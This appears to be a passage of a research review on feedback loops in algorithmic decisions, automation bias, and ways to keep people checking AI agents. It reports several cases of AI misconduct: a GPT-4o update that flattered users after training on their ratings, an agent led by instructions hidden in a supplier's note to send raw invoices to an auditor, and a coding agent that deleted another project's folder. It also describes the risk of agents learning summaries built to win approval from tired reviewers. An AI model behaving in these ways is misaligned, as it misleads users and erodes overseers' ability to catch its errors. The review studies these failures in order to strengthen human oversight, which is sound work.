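Critics objected that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime, that it uses reported crimes instead of arrests, and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which analyses data for truth commissions and courts. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police records with a health survey. Their data included incidents that didn't lead to an arrest, and about 65% of the incidents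 involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. She added that reports can be biased too, since some communities call the police less than others. These are reasonable answers, but the size of the disparity in Oakland is still weak evidence about burglary, which victims usually report themselves.

A newer simulation suggests that the bias doesn't always grow or run in the same direction. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions. It compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, which sends officers wherever recent crime has been densest. PredPol caught the largest share of crimes under seven of the eight sets of conditions and had the smallest racial gap in police presence under five. But patrols became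 more unevenly spread between neighbourhoods under all eight, and the racial gap grew under four or six, depending on the measure.

When the simulation used only aggravated assaults, PredPol increasingly favoured sending police to Black neighbourhoods, but when it used all crimes, PredPol mostly shifted towards white ones. Some of these changes may not be due to feedback, because the researchers used real crime records and the locations of crime changed during the year. They also assumed that patrols never deter anyone.

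### What happened on real patrols

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 small boxes to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm behind PredPol or a human analyst chose the day's boxes. Which one did so was random, and the officers didn't know whose map they had.

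The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days. But the algorithm's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

This is good evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more biased than an analyst's choices did. It doesn't show that either was fair, because an equally biased analyst would produce the same result. It also doesn't test the feedback loop, because algorithm and analyst days alternated at random, so any bias that built up in the crime records could have affected both. In addition, the algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which depend less on where officers go than drug arrests do. Brantingham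 and colleagues thought there might be reason for pessimism about a system trained on arrests.

Two of them, Brantingham and Mohler, had also worked on the 2015 study of whether the trial reduced crime. Several of that study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023) came closer to observing the loop. She studied a US jurisdiction of more than a million people whose police used PredPol. In November 2019 the force changed the types of crime the program used, which changed the boxes officers saw. The program kept generating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols.

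Serious crime fell by nearly 30%, or about three crimes per 1,000 boxes per shift, in boxes that officers were told to patrol. A program that learns from these records will lower its estimate for those boxes and send officers elsewhere, so the loop corrects itself. But reports of gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, perhaps because officers were close enough to hear them or because residents were more willing to call. PredPol also used these reports as data, so they would have drawn patrols back to the same boxes. If every record counts equally, the fall in crime outweighs the extra reports, but a program that relied mainly on gunshot reports could have created a loop like the urn's.

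Arrests for serious violence fell among white people but not among Black people. A program trained on arrests would therefore have received data with a wider racial gap than before. Jabri did not track the predictions through later rounds to check whether any gap grew.

The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 5.9 million actual PredPol predictions, which found persistent disparities by race and income between the neighbourhoods the program targeted and those it didn't. A feedback loop would produce such disparities, but old records can produce them without a loop, as they did in Oakland.

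### Training on a model's own answers

An algorithm's answers can also become labels directly. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of people who let a program tag their photos before putting them online. The program's makers later collect those photos to train the next version, which treats the old version's tags as correct answers.

Suppose a collection of photos shows women in hospital clothing, with two-thirds tagged "nurse" and one-third "doctor". If nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two, a program that always picks the more likely tag, as the network in the faces experiment did, will tag every new photo "nurse". Once these new photos have doubled the collection, 83% of the tags will be "nurse". A program that instead picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%, but it is right only 56% of the time, compared with 67%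 for the program that always picks "nurse". Developers therefore have a reason to prefer the program that distorts the data.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far the bias can grow. Let δ be the largest gap between the bias in a model's answers and the bias in the data it learned from. If δ doesn't increase as the data grows, the total bias added, over any number of rounds, is at most

δ ÷ (share of new labels that come from people).

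The limit is 2δ if people supply half of the new labels and 5δ if they supply a fifth. A model that reproduces the mix of answers in its data has a small δ and stays stable even when it supplies most of the labels.

Their experiments mostly fit this. In one, half of the pictures showed dogs, and the model's share of "dog" answers was close to half. After about 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of new labels, that share had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The model's accuracy improved because it had more data to learn from.

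In another experiment, a model labelled people in pictures of activities that the data associated with women. Women made up 70% of the people in the data but 90% in the first model's answers, so δ started at about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the share of women had reached 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half. The share of men also rose for activities associated with men.

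The proof assumes that the human labels are independent of the model, but when a reviewer confirms a score without opening the file, the label is recorded as human even though it comes from the model. Suppose a bank trains only on decisions signed by its employees, who confirm 80% of the scores without opening the files. People then effectively supply only a fifth of the labels, so the limit is 5δ, rather than the δ the bank would get if it counted every label as human.

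Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more optimistic result, that even small amounts of independent data can gradually reduce a model's error. Suppose each new model learns from a mixture of 10% real data and 90% output from the previous model, and reproduces that mixture exactly. Each round then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so seven rounds remove about half. Progress is much slower if the developer keeps all the old data and adds each new mixture to it. The collection then has to become about 1,000 times larger before the error halves.

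Hardt calls the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model the "stable signal", and shows that retraining moves towards it under fairly general conditions. If the model's influence is very strong, the developer has to limit the size of the model's predictions in each round, and retraining may then recover only how cases rank. Moving towards the stable signal is reassuring if that signal is the truth, such as whether borrowers repay. But if a model learns from employees' decisions, the stable signal is the employees' own judgement, including any prejudice they had before they started using the model.

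### How less checking could make a bias grow

A simple model can connect people's reliance on a machine with the bias in its training data. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let h be the bias in an organisation's current decisions, for example the number of unjustified rejections per hundred applicants from one district. The organisation trains a machine on those decisions, and the machine multiplies their bias by k. Employees then make the next round of decisions. They give the machine a weight of w and their own judgement, which has a bias of h₀, the remaining weight of 1 − w. The bias in the next round is

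h(next) = (1 − w)h₀ + w × k × h.

An employee who accepts the machine's decision unread in 80% of cases and decides the other 20% herself has a w of 0.8, and w rises as she checks less.

If w × k is below 1, the bias eventually stops changing. Setting h(next) equal to h gives the level at which it settles:

h = (1 − w)h₀ ÷ (1 − w × k).

Suppose the employees' own bias is 3 points, and the machine enlarges whatever bias it learns by a fifth, so k is 1.2. Starting from decisions with a bias of 3 points, the model gives these results:

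| Weight given to the machine (w) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.75 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | Keeps growing |

Employees who give the machine half the weight add less than a point to their original bias. At a weight of 0.8, with the same machine, the bias ends up five times as large as it started. Above 0.83, w × k is greater than 1 and the bias grows until it reaches some limit outside the model, such as rejecting everyone.

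The first round looks almost the same in all three cases, so an early audit wouldn't reveal which one the organisation is in. The bias also grows slowly. At 0.8, it takes 17 rounds to get halfway from 3 to 15, which is 17 years if the organisation retrains its machine yearly, or 17 months if it retrains monthly.

The bias does not grow if k is 1 or less. At exactly 1, it stays at 3 points however much people defer to the machine. If k and w are both 0.8, it falls to about 1.7, so relying on the machine makes decisions fairer. Checking the machine less therefore makes a bias grow only if the machine also exaggerates the bias it learns. In the faces experiment by Glickman and Sharot, k was about 5, so the bias would keep growing at any w above 0.2. For decisions with a clear right answer, k should be much closer to 1.

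The model assumes that all training labels come from employees' decisions. If a quarter came from accurate, unbiased records instead, then with w at 0.8 and k at 1.2 the bias would settle at about 2.1 points, below the employees' own bias, instead of at 15. But the records have to cover the people the organisation might be treating unfairly. A bank's repayment records don't cover those people if it has stopped lending to them.

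The model also treats the employees' own bias as fixed. Staff turnover could help keep it fixed if recruits bring judgement that the machine hasn't yet influenced, but it could change it if they learn the job by studying past decisions. In the extreme case, everyone's own bias matches that of the last round of decisions. The bias then grows by 16% a round when w is 0.8 and k is 1.2, without levelling off. Employees who adopt the machine's bias would also push the bias upward.

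In practice, w and k would not stay constant. Employees might notice a large bias and stop trusting the machine, which would lower w. They might also get used to the bias, or lose the skill to recognise it. Engineers could test each new version and withdraw one that was clearly unfair.

### What has been seen outside simulations

Training on their own outputs has reinforced the habits of some deployed AI systems. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models began mentioning goblins and similar creatures. A reward in the training of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured such language. The models produced more of it, OpenAI reused some of their answers as training examples, and later models became even more likely to produce it. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's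 goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data.

OpenAI found the loop in its own records, which is stronger evidence than a simulation. But it doesn't say how much of the increase came from the reused answers rather than the original reward. The loop also ran mostly from one model to the next, without tired employees approving the answers that mentioned goblins.

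People's approval played a larger part in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert recounts in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that these ratings overpowered the main rewards, and the model began to validate almost anything users told it. This shows that approval given carelessly or in response to flattery can change a deployed model. But this was a single round of feedback, and OpenAI stopped it before anyone could see whether a second would be worse.

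Much less evidence comes from workplaces where employees review decisions about other people. Jabri observed how a program's recommendations change the records it learns from, and experiments show that people adopt a biased machine's answers. But the evidence that a bias grows steadily over many rounds of retraining comes almost entirely from equations and simulations.

In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on how people and recommendation systems influence each other, and found only a handful of studies that modelled the whole loop. One reason is that most data sets record what people chose but not what the system had recommended, and outsiders don't know how often companies retrain their systems. Pedreschi and colleagues call for studies that record the recommendations, people's reactions and the retraining in every round.

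## Measures that keep people checking, and how well they work

Employers can address the feedback loop one part at a time, with separate measures for inattention, deference to wrong advice, lost skill and biased data. Researchers have tested most of these measures only in short experiments, so the effects may be quite different for people who check a machine every day for years.

### Letting people see the machine fail

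Letting people see a machine fail does much more to keep them checking it than telling them it can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had 24 engineering students run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. A computer aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and none for the rest.

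In the test that followed, the aid announced nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had seen it miss faults in practice, 18% overlooked this one, compared with 80% of those who had only heard the warning. The first group also checked the system's readings more often while everything seemed normal, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault later, the groups did about equally well (18% and 22% overlooked it). The second group had learned the same lesson from one real failure, so the benefit of including failures in training is that people learn it when nothing is at stake.

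The training didn't carry over to wrong diagnoses, though. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, people who were given wrong diagnoses in practice then checked diagnoses more carefully but did not look harder for missed faults. Training therefore has to include every kind of failure that matters. It also won't help everyone, since about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that contradicted it.

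This training needs a simulator that can fail on demand, and time to use it. Each group had about a dozen students, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The students also practised and took the test on the same day, so nobody knows how soon they would have needed a reminder.

### Accountability for accuracy

Holding people responsible for errors gives them a personal reason to check. In the earlier example, an employee who loses 50 from an error has reason to check only if the machine is wrong more than once in 20 cases. If her employer raises that loss to 500, she has reason to check if the machine is wrong more than once in 200.

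Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. In 2000, however, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that in an experiment with 181 participants, those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Pilots may already feel responsible for a safe flight, in which case being held accountable in an experiment would make little difference.

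Holding people accountable takes few resources, but it can distort their decisions because they answer only for errors that someone discovers. A loan officer who is blamed only for bad loans has a reason to check high scores but accept low ones without checking.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An employer can also make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar measures, known as cognitive forcing, in 2021. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made separate decisions. But in a later study, 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three of the measures failed, especially among participants who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

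The heart-sound experiment suggests a reason, because people who answered first often had the right answer and then gave it up. Answering first makes a person think about the case, but it doesn't help her judge who is right when she and the machine disagree. It therefore helps when people rely on the machine to save effort, but not when they believe it is more likely to be right than they are.

It also uses up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, and people dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective forcing measures frustrating or cumbersome. The measure probably makes more sense for a sample of cases, or for the most serious ones, than for every case.

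### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In five studies with 731 people, published in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, according to *AI Watchdog*'s summary. A route drawn through a maze meets this condition because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, but a paragraph arguing for a diagnosis usually doesn't, because the reader needs medical knowledge to find a flaw.

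In the rule for when a check is worth making, a good explanation lowers c, the cost of checking. If c falls from 2 to 0.5, checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of one in 1,600 instead of one in 400. But if the explanation is also so persuasive that its readers catch 20% of errors instead of 80%, the threshold returns to one in 400, and each check catches only a quarter as many errors as before.

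### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. An employer can likewise plant errors in loan files or an AI agent's commands, as long as a planted command does nothing if someone approves it. In its study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic in effect planted one error per person.

Planting errors should help reviewers catch bad cases by making them less rare, because people miss rare targets more often. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and the employer plants two dangerous requests in every 100, a reviewer sees dangerous requests about 21 times as often. She will probably also refuse more harmless requests.

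Planted errors also give an employer a measurement that ordinary work can't. When a reviewer rejects fewer and fewer requests, she may have stopped reading or the machine may have improved, and the approval rate doesn't show which. The employer knows the right answer for each planted error, so it can count how many she catches. A reviewer who sees 100 requests a day would meet 50 planted errors in 25 working days. If she catches 80% of them, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish her from someone who catches half.

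Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that employers respond to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that tracking missed errors is workplace surveillance, that managers could use it to judge performance, and that measures tend to become less reliable when people are judged by them. Gan and Gan add that the results apply only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers who learn what planted errors look like may get better at spotting them without getting better at spotting real ones.

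### Approval requests that show the consequences

A reviewer can pay close attention and still approve a harmful action if the request leaves out what she needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name are both fine, and the request breaks the user's rule only because the agent copied the invoices into the file several steps earlier.

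In the experiment, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. A quarter of the volunteers saw a short description of the action, as in an ordinary approval prompt. Another quarter saw its exact details. The rest also saw the user's original instruction and the agent's earlier steps, either in a chronological log or in a summary with a sentence connecting the relevant steps, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The log and the summary contained the same facts, and neither indicated whether the action broke the rule.

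| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. The summary did better than the log by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. For violations that depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the summary or the log.

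The extra time needed to prevent one unsafe approval depends on how common unsafe requests are. Reviewers took about 17 seconds longer with the summary than with the short description. If half of all requests are unsafe, as in the study, that adds up to less than two minutes for each unsafe approval avoided. If one in 1,000 is unsafe and reviewers behave the same way, it adds up to about 15 hours, and they also refuse roughly 190 more legitimate requests for each unsafe approval avoided. They would probably do worse than this, because they would get used to the summaries too. An agent that asks permission for everything can't reasonably show a detailed screen every time.

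### Fewer requests

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reduced permission requests by letting people set limits on the permissions they gave. For example, a user could let the agent search one folder from then on, instead of choosing between one search and unlimited searching. The agent asked again only when it was about to go outside the limits. In a test with 16 people, 42% of the agent's actions went ahead under a permission they had already given. People chose a lasting permission in 46% of their decisions, compared with 13% when every lasting permission was unlimited, and 15 of the 16 preferred the new system. But the paper doesn't report whether people made fewer mistakes with it, and any mistake in a lasting permission is repeated each time the agent uses it.

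Yan tested a more ambitious version, in which people set the rules before the agent started work. The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones. Another 35 people set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each of these, forbid it or require the agent to ask first.

The people who wrote rules blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the simulated day. They approved 67% of the unwanted actions the agent asked about, which accounted for 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

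That 67% partly reflects who saw the requests, since people who had forbidden something never got a request about it. But this can't explain why the group blocked fewer unwanted actions overall. Writing the rules may have made people feel that the agent was already under control, though Yan didn't test this. Some people in this group also joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

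The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. The rules that forbade something stopped all 31 unwanted actions they covered, but people wrote only 16 such rules. People seem reluctant to decide in advance, and a rule that requires asking them first leaves them to make the same decision later, when they are busier.

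### An automated check in place of routine approvals

Some companies now let an automated check handle most approvals, as in the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent. Such a check can work much better than a tired person. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that tracked where each file came from and blocked actions that broke the user's rule or that the program couldn't assess. Two AI agents carried out unauthorised actions in 110 of 240 simulated attacks without the program and in 13 with it. The program also stopped 8 of the 214 legitimate tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed. These results relied on a complete record of what the agents did. When part of the record was missing, the program detected 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%.

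A check that asks a person about suspicious actions, instead of blocking them, loses much of this advantage. In a third group of Yan's study, 44 people reviewed only the ten of 18 actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven unwanted ones. Even with fewer requests to review, they approved 46% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed all 18.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a check catches nine of the ten. If the check blocks those nine, one dangerous action goes through. If it instead asks a user who approves 46% of them, about five go through, four of them with the user's approval. People would probably refuse clearly dangerous actions more often than they refused Yan's airport lounge pass. Still, it makes sense for a check to block whatever a rule can identify as dangerous, and to ask people only about cases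 that need judgement.

The check also shifts the problem of over-reliance from the agent to the check, which people now have to supervise instead. They will tend to assume that an action is safe because the check let it through, which is how omission errors arise. The check will fail less often than the agent, so people will be less ready when it does. Because they no longer see the routine actions, they will also know less about what the agent normally does.

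They may also misunderstand what the check is for and assume that it enforces their own limits. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions through the automated check in Anthropic's coding agent, and it approved 1,428 of 1,435 actions. By the researchers' definition, 291 of the actions went beyond what the user had agreed to, and the check stopped six of them. In one case, an agent working on one project deleted a folder that belonged to another. The check was working as designed, since it was built to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves, and many of the 291 were probably harmless.

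A written summary of consequences has the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias it was meant to prevent, and they haven't yet tested whether people would notice such an error. Users can at least open the events behind each statement. Someone should regularly examine a random sample of the actions an automated check approved, because the problems it missed don't trigger alerts.

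An organisation can also prepare for its checker to fail. In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the strongest checker catches only 21.5% of errors when that checker stops working. If its staff accept false alarms in 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% without any extra skill. This would delay a lot of legitimate work, but only until the checker is working again.

### Regular work without the machine

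Scheduled practice is meant to counter skill loss. Regulators already require it in some jobs. Airline pilots, for example, must have made recent landings. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty, and every operator takes a test each year.

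Gan and Gan propose similar rules for people who check automated work. Checkers would do a minimum amount of checking without the machine, take regular tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fell below the standard. The standard would be based on the share of errors they must catch, not on hours. There is no good evidence yet on how many cases this would take. Recent practice is associated with better manual flying, but Gan and Gan accept that existing research doesn't isolate the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to catch errors.

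Practicing without AI on real cases can harm the people concerned. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%, and she handles 500 of 10,000 cases a year alone, she will make about 50 more errors than the AI would. She can avoid most of these extra errors by writing down her own answer and then looking at the AI's before anyone acts on it. The practice then mainly takes extra time, and her written answers show whether she is keeping her skill.

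### Labels without advice, and audits after review

Those unaided answers can also keep a machine's bias out of the next machine. In the earlier model of an organisation that trains each new machine on its own decisions, employees had a bias of 3 points, gave the machine 80% of the weight, and ended up with a bias of 15 points. Now suppose that a share s of the training labels comes from employees who didn't see the machine's advice. With the same symbols as before, the bias settles at

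h = h₀ × (1 − w + w × k × s) ÷ (1 − w × k × (1 − s)).

If 5% of the labels are unaided, the bias settles at about 8.5 points instead of 15. With 10% it settles at 6.5, and with 25% at 4.7. If the organisation trains the machine only on the unaided labels, the bias settles at about 3.5 points, but the machine has much less data to train on.

Like the model's other numbers, these are invented, but they suggest that even a small unaided sample could make a large difference. The organisation has to pick the cases at random and hide the machine's advice, because people can't simply ignore a score they have seen. The method also depends on employees being less biased than the machine. The people who kept misjudging tissue samples after the AI was turned off would have passed on its bias in their unaided labels.

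Hiding advice does nothing to prevent selective override. To detect it, an organisation must audit the final decisions as well as the algorithm. Comparing the gap between groups in the algorithm's recommendations with the gap in the final decisions shows whether reviewers narrowed or widened it.

Such an audit needs many cases. Suppose reviewers override 10% of recommendations for one group and 20% for another. With 200 recommendations for each group, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. With 20 for each, which may be all that one reviewer handles in a month, the standard error is about 11 points and the gap could easily be chance. An audit can therefore reveal a problem in a department long before it can identify the employee responsible. To tell which group's decisions were wrong, the auditor also needs outcomes or a careful second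 review of the files.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or score borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

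The Act originally set these rules to apply from August 2026. Amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys.

Making people aware of these errors is a weak remedy on its own. Skitka tested it in the experiment in which people worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the computer's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told that they could verify and 3.31 for those told that they must. The explanation made no difference to omission errors. Neither the order to verify nor the word "Verify"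 next to every instruction significantly affected either kind of error.

When the computer misses something, nothing prompts people to remember their training, whereas a wrong instruction can. This may be why the spacecraft students who had only heard a warning did so badly the first time the computer missed a fault. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

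An organisation could take the legal requirement as a reason to do more than hold a training session. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. But it does require, with some exceptions, that when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two people separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, but they shared one screen and one task. Two people who don't know each other's answers can't leave the checking to each other in the same way, although both may still defer to the machine.

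### Do AI agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that such measures are urgent because the way companies now build AI agents damages the abilities that oversight depends on. An agent produces more plans, reasoning and intermediate results than anyone can follow, and keeps asking for approval. People respond with shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent plan or assuming code is right because it passed its tests. The agent also does the work that would have kept them skilled. If developers then train on approvals as a sign of success, the next agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people will approve.

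They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, and recommend many of the measures described above, along with enforced breaks and shared shifts. They also want employers to drop output targets that discourage careful checking, and not to assign oversight to people who benefit when the agent's work is approved.

Some of their evidence is thin. It consists of developers' descriptions of their own boredom and a study of brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Neither measures whether people have become worse at catching an agent's mistakes. The training loop they predict is plausible and resembles what happened when OpenAI trained a model on users' thumbs-up ratings, but they don't demonstrate it in agents.

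Better tools are the most serious challenge to their position. If people fail because they lack information and face too many requests, designers can fix both problems without first restoring attention or skill. In Hossain and colleagues' study, a better screen more than halved unsafe approvals among people with no special training, and an automated block needed no reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but reply that long use of AI weakens the judgement people need to use them, and that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. Yan's study partly supports them, because people who got fewer and better-chosen requests still approved nearly half of the unwanted actions. But the whole session took about 11 minutes, so the study doesn't show that using agents had worn those people down. The tools are therefore the better-tested way to reduce bad decisions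 in the short term, while the case for breaks, rotation and practice rests on older research into fatigue and skill decay.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it targets | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine failures in training | Complacency | 18% overlooked the first missed fault, against 80% after a warning only; one small experiment | Simulator and training time; each kind of failure needs its own practice |
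| Accountability for accuracy | Saving effort | Helped in one experiment, no significant effect on pilots | Defensive decisions |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Commission errors | Helped in some tasks, failed in others | Most of the time saved by the machine; frustration |
| Explanations | Effort of checking | Helped only when checking was easier than solving | Can make wrong advice more persuasive |
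| Planted errors | Missing rare failures | Good for measuring what people catch; indirect evidence that they improve it | Reviewers' time, false alarms, surveillance |
| Showing consequences in approval requests | Missing information | Unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 24% | Twice the time per request; slightly more refusals of legitimate work |
| Permissions with limits | Too many requests | 42% of actions needed no new request; effect on mistakes unknown | A mistaken permission applies repeatedly |
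| Rules written by users | Too many requests | People blocked 40% of unwanted actions, against 60% with individual approval | Time to write the rules |
| Automated check that blocks | Habituation to routine approvals | Unauthorised actions fell from 46% to 5% of simulated attacks | Some legitimate work; people come to rely on the check |
| Regular work without the machine | Skill decay | Indirect, mostly from pilots | Slower work, and more errors if nobody compares the answers |
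| Labels without machine advice | Bias in training data | Calculation only | Unaided work on a random sample |
| Audits after human review | Selective override | Can find gaps that an audit of the algorithm misses | Detailed records and many cases |
| Teaching people about automation bias | Commission errors | People followed 43% of wrong instructions, against 64%; no effect on omission errors | Cheap, but may replace stronger measures |
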